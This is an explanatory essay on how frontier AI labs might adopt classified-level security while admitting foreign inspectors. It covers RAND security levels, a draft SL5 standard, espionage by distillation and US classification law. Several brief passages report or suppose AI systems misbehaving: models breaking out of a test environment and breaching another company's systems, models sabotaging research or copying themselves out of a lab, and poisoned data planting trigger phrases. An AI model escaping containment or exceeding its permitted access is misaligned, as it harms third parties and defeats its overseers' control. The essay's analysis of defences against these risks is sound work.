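# Classified-level security for frontier AI labs and access for foreign inspectors

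## Why AI labs are asked both to keep foreigners out and to let inspectors in

Frontier AI labs are the companies, and in some countries the state bodies, that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some officials and researchers want these labs to guard their work as closely as governments guard military and intelligence secrets, or want governments to take over the labs. Others want the labs to admit foreign inspectors, who would check whether each country was complying with an international agreement on AI. These aims conflict because inspectors would want to see many of the same things as spies.

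Suppose the United States and China agree to cap the computing power that either may spend on training a new AI model. Some months later, a Chinese inspector arrives at an American lab to check whether it has exceeded the cap. The researchers who know the answer work in a SCIF (Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility), a room or building that the US government has accredited for highly classified intelligence work. They leave their phones outside, their computers have no link to the public internet, and the staff at the door admit only people on an access list. Under the ordinary rules, the inspector could not be on that list. The inspector might learn how the lab trains its models if allowed inside, but otherwise can report only what the lab chooses to disclose.

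The inspector's job is verification, which means checking whether a party to an agreement is keeping it. The United States is the host, because its site is being inspected. China, which sent the inspector, is the inspecting party, though an international body could also fill that role. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by independent scientists for the UN Scientific Advisory Board, adds that developers should be able to prove claims about a training run or a safety test without compromising the system's security or giving up proprietary information. The methods it lists are human audits, software records that are hard to falsify, monitoring devices in the hardware, and legal protection for whistleblowers. Experts disagree widely about the hardware. The most optimistic estimate that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible. This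 disagreement is one reason human inspectors are discussed at all.

Classified information is information whose disclosure a government restricts by law on national security grounds. US officials mark it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the harm they expect if it gets out. To read it, a person needs a security clearance, which is an official finding, after a background investigation, that they may receive such information. They must also need the particular information for their job, so a physicist with a Top Secret clearance has no right to browse a codebreaker's files.

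### What a lab holds that is worth stealing

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies the file containing them has the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on a pocket-sized drive but is slow to smuggle out over a network. At one gigabit per second, the transfer takes nearly four and a half hours. If the lab limits its outgoing connection to ten megabits per second, it takes more than eighteen days, which gives security staff a fair chance of noticing. An inspector on an escorted visit without electronic devices could hardly take the weights at all.

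Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods by which a lab trains better models, are much harder to keep from a visitor than model weights, because many are short enough to explain in conversation. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Leon Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Feith told the House Intelligence Committee in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* that Ding had taken over 2,000 pages of confidential material about AI while quietly setting up a company in China. As plain text, 2,000 pages come to about six megabytes, roughly 300,000 times less than the weights in the example above. The most important idea might fit on a single page, which a visitor could memorise. Someone who steals a method still needs chips and engineers to train a model with it, whereas someone who steals weights needs only enough chips to run them.

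Labs also hold security findings, made by their staff and their models, about flaws in other people's software, the labs' own defences and the safeguards on their models. A finding can be as short as an algorithmic secret, but it loses most of its value once somebody repairs the flaw. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, found a previously unknown vulnerability and then breached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Inspectors under an AI safety agreement would probably ask for the full record of such an incident, which attackers could use as instructions until engineers repaired the flaws.

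### Why both demands are live in 2026

The espionage warnings have come mostly from Washington and mostly concern China. In April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of copying American models by distillation. To distil a model, a developer asks it questions, often millions of them, and trains a new model on the answers. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the actors used proxy accounts to escape detection. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

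The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency repeated the charge in a September advisory on what the NSA called "industrial-scale distillation campaigns". The agencies called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress in AI depends on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee put some of its material in a classified annex, so outsiders can assess only part of the evidence.

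Distillation doesn't require a visit to the lab, and a SCIF would not stop it while the company sells access to its models. The argument for closing off the labs therefore has to rest on hackers and insiders. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July, Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies", according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Feith contrasted today's labs, whose researchers travel, change jobs, publish, and work with contractors and cloud providers, with the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb partly in the New Mexico desert. He also recalled that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. Most of this testimony concerns the labs' vulnerability rather than known thefts. The firmest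 public evidence in it is the conviction of Ding, who was an employee, not a visitor.

Much of the pressure in the other direction came from inside the labs. On 28 July 2026, a week after the hearing, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" that would let the world control the speed of automated AI development. They also wrote that society might need time to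 develop "security measures", among other things, but didn't specify whether they meant protection against spies or against the models themselves.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the statement, which both companies endorsed. An early count quoted by thezvi listed 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, together about 4 per cent of those companies' staff. By 4 August the total had passed 1,300, according to *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office.

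The signatories did not ask for a pause or mention inspectors. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party's support. Inspection comes up because of the competition they described. No lab can risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The same goes for countries, so each would want proof that the other had slowed. Eight days after the statement, Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, proposed "whole-lab inspection", under which American and Chinese inspectors would have broad access to each other's AI companies.

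Governments are still far from agreeing to inspections of AI labs. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to the Associated Press (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). President Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance (2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to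 keep humans in charge of military AI*). None of these reported commitments limits the training of models or provides for anyone to inspect a lab.

### Three kinds of foreign inspector

The risk an inspector poses to a lab's secrets and the value of the findings both depend heavily on who sent the inspector. An official of a rival state, like the Chinese visitor in the example, has the strongest reason to take secrets home and may have orders to do so. But Chinese leaders are also most likely to believe that official, which matters if the visit is meant to persuade Beijing that the Americans are complying with the cap.

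An inspector from an ally such as Britain is easier to admit, because the United States and its close allies already have standing arrangements for exchanging classified information. These provide a legal route, at least in principle. But a British inspector's report would do little to reassure China. Allied inspection makes more sense when the allies themselves want reassurance, for instance because they have joined the same agreement or depend on American models. Even then, the lab might worry about commercial secrets, since allied countries have their own AI companies.

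Inspectors from an international body answer to that body, not to a government. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors check that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Some inspectors' nationalities still concern the host, which can object to particular people. This protects secrets but also gives the host some say over who inspects it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board described a lighter role for such a body, in which developers would notify it or their own government before training a highly capable model, and computing providers would check for the notification before granting access. The board recognised that rivals may struggle to find a third party they all trust.

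### Security, classification and state control

"Locking down" an AI lab can mean strong security, legal classification or state control. A lab can have strong security without the other two. The inspector in the example would face a different obstacle under each of the three.

A lab achieves strong security by isolating computers, searching people at the door, checking the backgrounds of staff and letting very few of them near the weights. A private company can choose to do all of this, and could aim for Security Level 5, the top of a five-level scale from the research institute RAND, without holding any legally classified documents. Feith recommended roughly this arrangement, in which the government would give labs threat intelligence and help with vetting, and the labs would meet serious standards for access and monitoring. Feith also warned against turning every promising start-up into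 a classified defence contractor.

When a lab sets its own security rules, the inspector's difficulty is practical. The lab may have no terminal on which a visitor can read records without altering them, and the inspector's instruments would break the rule against outside electronics. But the lab can change its rules to admit the inspector, provided that export law allows it to show the technology to a foreigner. If its room was built to SCIF standards but has no government accreditation and holds nothing classified, the lab's head of security could sign the inspector in.

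Legal classification takes that decision away from the company. Once the government has classified a training method, a manager who knowingly shows it to an unauthorised foreigner risks prosecution, whatever the reason. An authorised government official must first declassify the method or approve its release. The restriction applies to the information itself, including what an engineer says over lunch and what the inspector writes in a notebook, so moving the meeting to an ordinary office would not help.

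Classification can cover only part of a company's work. In May 2026 the US Department of War announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to deploy AI on its classified networks, according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). The companies remain private, and the agreements cover the use of their models on military networks, not the research that produced them.

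State control is government power to direct a lab's work, whether through contract, compulsion, part ownership or nationalisation. It does not require classification. In mid-2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, as Nolan reported. The government could decide who used the models without classifying the labs' research.

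State control changes who decides whether inspectors get in and who answers their questions. A private lab may have its own reasons to show a clean record, and its employees may be willing to report a breach. A lab under state direction answers to the same government whose compliance China wants to check, and its employees have more to fear from speaking openly. But that government could also order the lab to admit inspectors over its managers' objections, which would be harder with a company free to refuse.

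## What classified-level security would require of an AI lab

A lab that keeps out hobbyist hackers may still have little protection against a foreign intelligence service, so calling a lab "secure" means little without naming the attacker. For model weights, RAND (2024) defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacks that a lab at each level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacks the lab could probably stop | Who might carry them out |
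|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers, or experienced ones who attack targets at random |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | Individual professional hackers, or capable groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Attacks by crime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal hackers, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
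| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The strongest states, when they want one target above almost all others |

The same intelligence service can appear in both of the last two rows. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year, but they mount the largest operations rarely and tailor each one to a single target.

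RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at frontier labs, to decide what each level should contain. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building, and the experts scored how feasible each was for each class of attacker. The researchers generally put each defence in the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly attempt the attack it blocks. Each level also includes the defences of the levels below it. A lab at SL3 has a programme for detecting disloyal insiders, and its staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. At SL4 it also isolates the machines that store the weights, bans other devices near them and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave.

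The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about states, so the highest security levels rest on the least reliable judgments. RAND offered its lists as guidance rather than a complete standard, and they address only the theft of model weights.

### Aschenbrenner's list

In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that labs were protecting their secrets about as well as a random start-up would. He also described what it might take to keep out a state that had made AI its top espionage priority.

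Aschenbrenner wanted the data centres that train models, and those that run finished ones, to be cut off from outside networks and as well protected physically as the most secure military bases. All researchers would work in SCIFs, the secure facilities used for handling classified information. They would hold security clearances, take regular integrity tests, accept constant monitoring and have much less freedom to leave for another employer. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran, so that one bribed engineer could not start a program that copied the weights. The lab would use very little outside software, and the NSA or a similar body would keep trying to break in, to find weaknesses before an enemy did.

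Aschenbrenner admitted that he had no background in running security clearances and could only sketch the requirements, but he insisted that companies could not meet them alone. A company can't threaten its staff with prison for leaking, and few people outside government know how the best state hackers work. An expert he did not name estimated that even after a crash security programme by private companies, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority. This was one of his reasons for expecting an eventual government project.

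### The draft standard for Security Level 5

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned such demands into requirements that engineers could start building to. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose hundred or so technical members include government specialists and security engineers from frontier labs. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, skills years ahead of anything public, several years to work and up to $1 billion to spend.

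The task force wants labs to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and a vetting system. It protects more than RAND's scale did, including research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model. It also treats AI models as possible insider threats that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the lab, but leaves most defences against this to later versions.

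The network that Thiergart and colleagues describe has no outside connections, so a lab could not use it to sell access to a model over the internet. That would ruin most AI companies today, but the authors have in mind a lab close to automating AI research, whose best models are valuable for the research they do inside the company.

This network contains weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks that hold the most sensitive models and every system that needs direct access to their weights. An enclave runs only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature. Researchers can't experiment there by typing in commands. Experiments designed by a model run elsewhere on the wider network, in a confined environment with few privileges.

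A hardware limit caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave. At one megabit per second, stealing the weights of a two-terabyte model would take about 185 days, even if nobody noticed the theft. The same connection could carry about 20,000 words per second, which is plenty for a research team but perhaps not for a very large number of AI agents working at once. A lab could save capacity by sending only the model's answers, without its intermediate reasoning. The proposal does not yet specify a figure for the cap, and it warns that the method works only while the weights are much larger than the outputs the lab needs to send out.

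The cap makes it hard for a company to train one model at several sites. The sites must keep exchanging updates, which can be as large as the model itself, and the draft requires anything above the cap to travel between enclaves on encrypted physical media. The draft speculatively suggests that a courier might carry one day's updates at a time, but concedes that training across distant sites may prove infeasible.

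Ordinary traffic between the lab's buildings can use a cable with two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. The draft leaves open whether even this would withstand a state attacker. This question has become more pressing since US officials revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that can break certain encryption standards, as Mehta (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*.

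#### Rooms, people and chips

Every computer and terminal on the SL5 network must be in a red zone, a space that the lab builds to the relevant parts of Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US government's rules for SCIFs. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell that muffles conversation. Windows are allowed only if the fire code requires them, and they must be shielded and impossible to open. People enter through a mantrap, a small chamber with two interlocking doors that lets the lab check each person and stops anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones must stay outside. A black zone, which can be in the same building, contains only systems with no network path to the protected information.

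The shell also blocks the faint radio signals that all electronics give off, which a well-equipped spy outside can sometimes use to reconstruct data. Inside the enclaves, the racks that hold the most sensitive models get a second layer of shielding, specified to reduce a signal's power by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion. The paper does not settle whether labs need the full amount.

Thiergart and colleagues changed government rules in three ways to fit a private company. "SL5-protected information" replaces classified information, the company's own security chief accredits the room, and a private clearance replaces the government's. The security chief works for the company that wants the room approved, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether self-certification gives any meaningful assurance.

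The private clearance has five grades, called Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the model weights. Everyone fills in a version of the SF-86, the questionnaire used for US government clearances, and the lab checks the answers against sources that a private employer may legally consult. It also interviews applicants for SenL-4 and SenL-5 and their referees. Staff at SenL-3 and above must report foreign contacts, and those at SenL-4 and above must also give notice of travel. Staff at SenL-5 face additional restrictions that continue after they leave. The lab repeats the checks every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5.

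Anyone without SenL-5, including staff at SenL-4, must be escorted by a SenL-5 colleague the whole time they are in a red zone, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Because all terminals on the network are in red zones, researchers with a lower grade could not use them without an escort. An inspector would presumably enter on the same terms. The lab would have to either clear a large share of its researchers to SenL-5, which would make the grade less exclusive, or use a good deal of senior staff time for escorting.

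An AI chip must stay secure even if an attacker already controls the host computer, the ordinary computer to which the chip is attached. The chip must keep the host out of its memory, encrypt what it sends to other chips, refuse to run unsigned code and resist physical tampering. It must also support attestation, which means producing cryptographic proof of its identity and of the software it started up with. Current products do not meet these requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection still depends partly on the host's processor, and the commercial security model excludes physical attack. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data. Chip companies need years to design in such protections, so a lab would have to arrange for them years before it needs them.

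To secure its supply chain, the lab would investigate its suppliers and their suppliers, and examine critical parts for tampering, sometimes with X-rays. Thiergart and colleagues treat training data as part of the supply chain too, because someone might plant text on the web that teaches a model to behave badly when it encounters a particular phrase. The lab would therefore keep outside data in a separate area until software had screened it, and people would review whatever the software flagged. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that no existing screening method is good enough against a sophisticated attacker. This is a serious gap, because a lab can't do without outside data.

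RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) has since proposed a more modest building that avoids several of these problems. The design is for SL5 sites that only run finished models. It divides the site into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, devices that physically allow data to travel in only one direction. Critical components are built using formal methods, which means proving mathematically that a component does what its specification requires.

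According to RAND, such a site could be built now with proven technology. It would need fixed software, limited connections and very restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects. A research lab would find it hard to work under those conditions because it changes its software constantly. Even if governments built several of these sites, the methods for training the next model would remain in the labs' ordinary offices.

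### Protecting what researchers know

A bandwidth cap does very little to protect algorithmic secrets. The 2,000 pages that Leon Ding took from Google would pass through a one-megabit connection in less than a minute. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out a second scale for these secrets, with five levels matched to the same five classes of attacker.

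Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, someone who stole a year's worth of improvements could get the same result with roughly a third of the computing power. One paper identified 44 routes by which such methods can leak. Experts consulted for the paper rated human weaknesses, such as a careless conversation or a conference talk, as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker.

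Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means each employee sees only the part of the work that their job requires. The first two security levels (SL1 and SL2) involve little beyond good practice, and SL3 adds formal rules for labelling sensitive data and a programme against insider threats. At SL4 and SL5, researchers would work in isolated, shielded facilities after government-standard vetting. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that the lab might have to restrict remote work, travel and communication. A company could choose different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for its weights and SL2 for its methods, if it thought thieves were more likely to target the weights.

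Aschenbrenner thought the problem was manageable because only a few dozen people at a lab need the key details of any one breakthrough. He pointed to quantitative trading firms, which mostly keep their secrets even though an employee could give away the firm's advantage in an hour's conversation. The comparison is better evidence that labs could keep secrets from commercial rivals than from a foreign state, which can threaten an employee's relatives as well as offer money.

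### Where companies would need government help

Thiergart and colleagues call their clearance scheme the strongest approximation of government vetting that a private company can feasibly manage, but they doubt that it is strong enough. An employer can't consult an intelligence agency's files on an applicant, and privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor staff. They suggest that labs might get help through classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements, or a new law. Classified contracts would bring at least some of a lab's work under the rules for government secrets.

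The government could also help with equipment. Agencies and their contractors can buy encryption devices that the NSA has certified to a higher standard than the one in the draft. Under the Trusted Foundry programme, they can also buy some electronic components from manufacturers that the Pentagon has vetted, but a private company without a government contract can't.

Washington could offer this help and leave the choice to the labs, or it could compel them to reach a standard. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared four possibilities after studying security rules in seven US regimes, including those for nuclear and chemical plants:

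- Congress could pass a law requiring every developer of high-risk models to meet security standards, with inspections, government penetration tests and penalties.
- Federal agencies could buy AI only from developers that meet a standard.
- The industry could run its own certification scheme.
- Companies could regulate themselves while government shared intelligence and gave them wider access to its penetration testing and personnel vetting.

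The authors judged that the law would bring the most security and the heaviest burden, and self-regulation the least of both. Of the four options, they expected only the law to protect against state attackers. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (November 2026) that Washington should stop treating the security of frontier labs as a private business decision and treat it as a national security responsibility. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's original study, proposed a national programme to reach SL5 that would cover hardware, software, personnel and facilities together.

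### How secure the labs are now

The leading labs are still a long way from SL5. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3, according to Mehta. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". If so, some criminal groups and disloyal employees might still be able to get past their security, and a determined state would find it much easier.

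Anthropic had already acknowledged in an August risk report that its defences were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. A company has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness, so this admission is probably better evidence than an outsider's rating.

The labs are spending more on the problem, at least on staff. In *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, Ma (2026) reported, using figures compiled by Reuters, that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in the first ten and a half months of 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. A former NSA director also sits on OpenAI's board, and a former deputy director of the CIA advises Anthropic.

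In the autumn, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly planting a listening device in a company conference room, the kind of threat the new staff face. The Justice Department alleges that the engineer was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. The draft standard's ban on microphones in red zones is meant to prevent such bugging, but it depends on somebody finding the device at the door.

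Hiring investigators is also much quicker than rebuilding data centres. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* reports that the task force's host organisation expects labs on the present path will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier labs, according to her profile at MATS, a research training programme. Existing security standards offer limited help in the meantime. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* reports that the most widely used ones were not designed for AI training. The government's standards agency, NIST, published the first draft of its own threat and gap analysis, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, only in July 2026.

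### The cost in speed and in people

Strict security slows research, which gives companies a reason to hold back. Rosen said that to improve their security, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of suppliers and let fewer employees see sensitive information. All of this could delay new models. In a weight enclave, a small change to a program has to be tested and signed before anyone can learn whether it works. Compartments may also lead one team to repeat an experiment that has already failed for another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting algorithmic secrets to hurt productivity more than protecting weights, because a lab can lock away a file without affecting most people's daily work, but can't do the same with conversations and documents.

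Aschenbrenner replied that only the progress a country keeps matters. He compared an American lead that grows at 90 per cent of full speed with one that grows at full speed but is stolen at once. A lab that accepted a 10 per cent slowdown alone might lose ground to its American competitors, so he called this a tragedy of the commons and said that every lab would have to accept the slowdown together. This is an argument for binding rules like the law that Mitch and colleagues describe, since under a voluntary scheme any company could gain by doing less on security. Aschenbrenner also thought that a gradual start would hurt less than a sudden crackdown later, when the government lost patience.

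The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends on hypothetical numbers. Suppose that rivals steal half of what a lab discovers, so that its lead is 50 per cent of the progress it would make at full speed. If new security measures slow research by 10 per cent and reduce the theft to a quarter, the lead rises to 67.5 per cent. If they slow research by 40 per cent for the same reduction in theft, the lead falls to 45 per cent, and the lab would have done better without them. Aschenbrenner's source thought that private measures would probably fail against a determined China, which weakens the case for the measures that slow research most, unless government help makes them work.

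Some critics say that America could tolerate leaks and stay ahead by moving faster. Aschenbrenner answered that China might build data centres more quickly, in which case stolen methods would be enough for it to catch up or win. He added that a lead of one or two months would leave no time to make powerful systems safe, while a lead of one or two years might leave enough. This second argument is stronger because it holds even if the theft is only partial. An international agreement that limited how fast anyone could train new models would also weaken the critics' objection somewhat, since labs would have less to gain from hurrying.

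Classified-level security would also burden foreign researchers, whom American labs employ in large numbers. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet worked out how to vet non-US citizens to an equivalent standard. Giving a foreign employee access to a model can also raise questions of compliance with export law, even when the model is not a controlled item. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues against excluding these researchers and recommends personnel vetting together with technology control plans, the written arrangements that companies in other export-controlled industries have used for decades to manage what their foreign staff can see.

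## How government control turns company secrets into state secrets

The US government cannot classify a company's secret merely because a foreign spy would like to have it. The rules are in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009 and which FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1*, a guide to freedom-of-information law, lists as the current order. An official may classify information only if all four of these conditions hold:

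- The official has original classification authority, which is the power to declare something secret for the first time.
- The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone else produce it, or controls it.
- The information belongs to one of the categories in the order, such as military plans, cryptology, or scientific and technological matters relating to national security.
- The official can reasonably expect its unauthorised disclosure to damage national security.

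Suppose a private lab uses its own money to invent a way of training models with half the usual computing power. Officials with classification authority could easily argue that the method matters to national security. But the company owns the method and did not develop it for the government. The government does not control it either, because the order defines control narrowly, as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to the information. An agency that regulates the company or buys its products has no such authority over the method.

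Under the operating manual for classified work in American industry, a contractor's own ideas have long been eligible for classification if they incorporate classified information that the contractor had already received, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in them. Contractors can incorporate classified information without planning to. Anyone who puts classified facts into a new document must carry over the classification, so an engineer's notes that draw on one secret paragraph from an agency can become off limits to foreigners.

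A president can replace the order without asking Congress, as Obama did with George W. Bush's. A new order could define control more broadly, but it would bind mainly officials and contractors. The government would probably need a law to silence an engineer who has never held a clearance or signed a secrecy agreement.

### Secrets that need no government owner

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, or on producing the nuclear material for them, is classified as Restricted Data from the moment it exists, even if no official has marked it and the government doesn't own it. In 2001 the Department of Energy applied this category to parts of SILEX, a laser method for enriching uranium that a private Australian company had developed.

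The courts have never settled how far this power reaches. In 1979 the government won a preliminary injunction that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the writer had relied on unclassified sources. Officials dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

US law has no equivalent category for AI. Congress could create one but would struggle to define it, because companies and universities all over the world train models with overlapping methods. A broad definition would make ordinary machine-learning research a crime, and a narrow one might fail to cover the next important idea.

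The government can also impose secrecy on private inventions through the patent system. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies, and if they object to publication, it orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it. The inventor can claim compensation. The procedure normally starts with a patent application, but a lab that wants to hide a training method has little reason to file one, since a patent would publish the method.

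### Voluntary review

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed several agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out a compulsory licence.

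At this level of control, the government can classify its own tests, the threshold and the scores, while the company still owns the model. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, pointed out that developers without a clearance might not learn their own model's score. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that companies could face probing questions about their models' design and training data, and that hackers might target those details once they were stored in federal systems.

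The company can still invite a foreign inspector to look at the model if export law allows it. But it can't share the NSA's results, which an inspector under a safety agreement might want most.

The administration has also kept the unclassified part of the arrangement secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials announced in August that they had finished the voluntary framework but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. More than ten companies discussed it at a closed White House meeting on 4 August. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that only the companies present could see the details and that, for now, the government would not test open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

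Five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its criteria. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that lawmakers were criticizing an "ad-hoc" strategy while technology companies pitched ideas to keep receiving federal contracts. The White House still had not published its testing framework in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

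Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk in its model. If so, the company may not be the one to decide on a foreign visit, even under an arrangement described as "voluntary". A company that depends on federal goodwill would be unlikely to admit a Chinese inspector against the government's wishes, even if it had the legal right.

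### The December cryptography findings

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates. Three days earlier, the NSA and two other agencies had announced that American companies had disclosed such discoveries. The agencies did not consider them an immediate and widespread threat.

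Neither company described the findings as classified. Both produced them with their own staff and models, so the findings seem to fall outside Executive Order 13526. The order could apply to the NSA's assessment of which systems are exposed, because the government produced it. If the NSA shared any of that assessment during the consultations, the companies' records may now contain classified material mixed with their own.

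The NSA also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. The US government shared with a close ally what the companies were withholding from everyone else.

The White House published a statement from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, on the same day as the joint statement. Clayton reminded the companies of their commitments under the White House Accord. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) covers both statements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord on 29 September, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). It provides for independent audits and internal controls, but its commitments are only "morally binding"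 (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

The government has therefore gained considerable influence over two companies' most sensitive discoveries without owning them. If an inspector asked either lab what its unreleased models had done that autumn, the lab would surely consult the US government before answering.

### Classified contracts

When a lab works under a classified contract, it produces information for the government, so the government can classify the results. The contracting agency tells the lab in writing which parts of the work are secret. A foreigner who wants to see those parts needs the agency's approval, but the lab still decides who may visit the rest of its offices.

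Suppose an agency took one of the commercial models on the Pentagon's classified networks and trained a copy of it on secret documents. The agency would have good reason to classify the copy's weights, because the copy might reproduce the documents. The original model would remain an ordinary commercial product.

The engineers are harder to divide between secret and public work. If they learned something from the secret copy that improved the next public model, the agency and the company would have to work out whether the lesson was classified. A cautious company might move everyone who worked on either model into the secure building. The area closed to foreigners would then grow without any change in the law or nationalisation.

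### Compulsion

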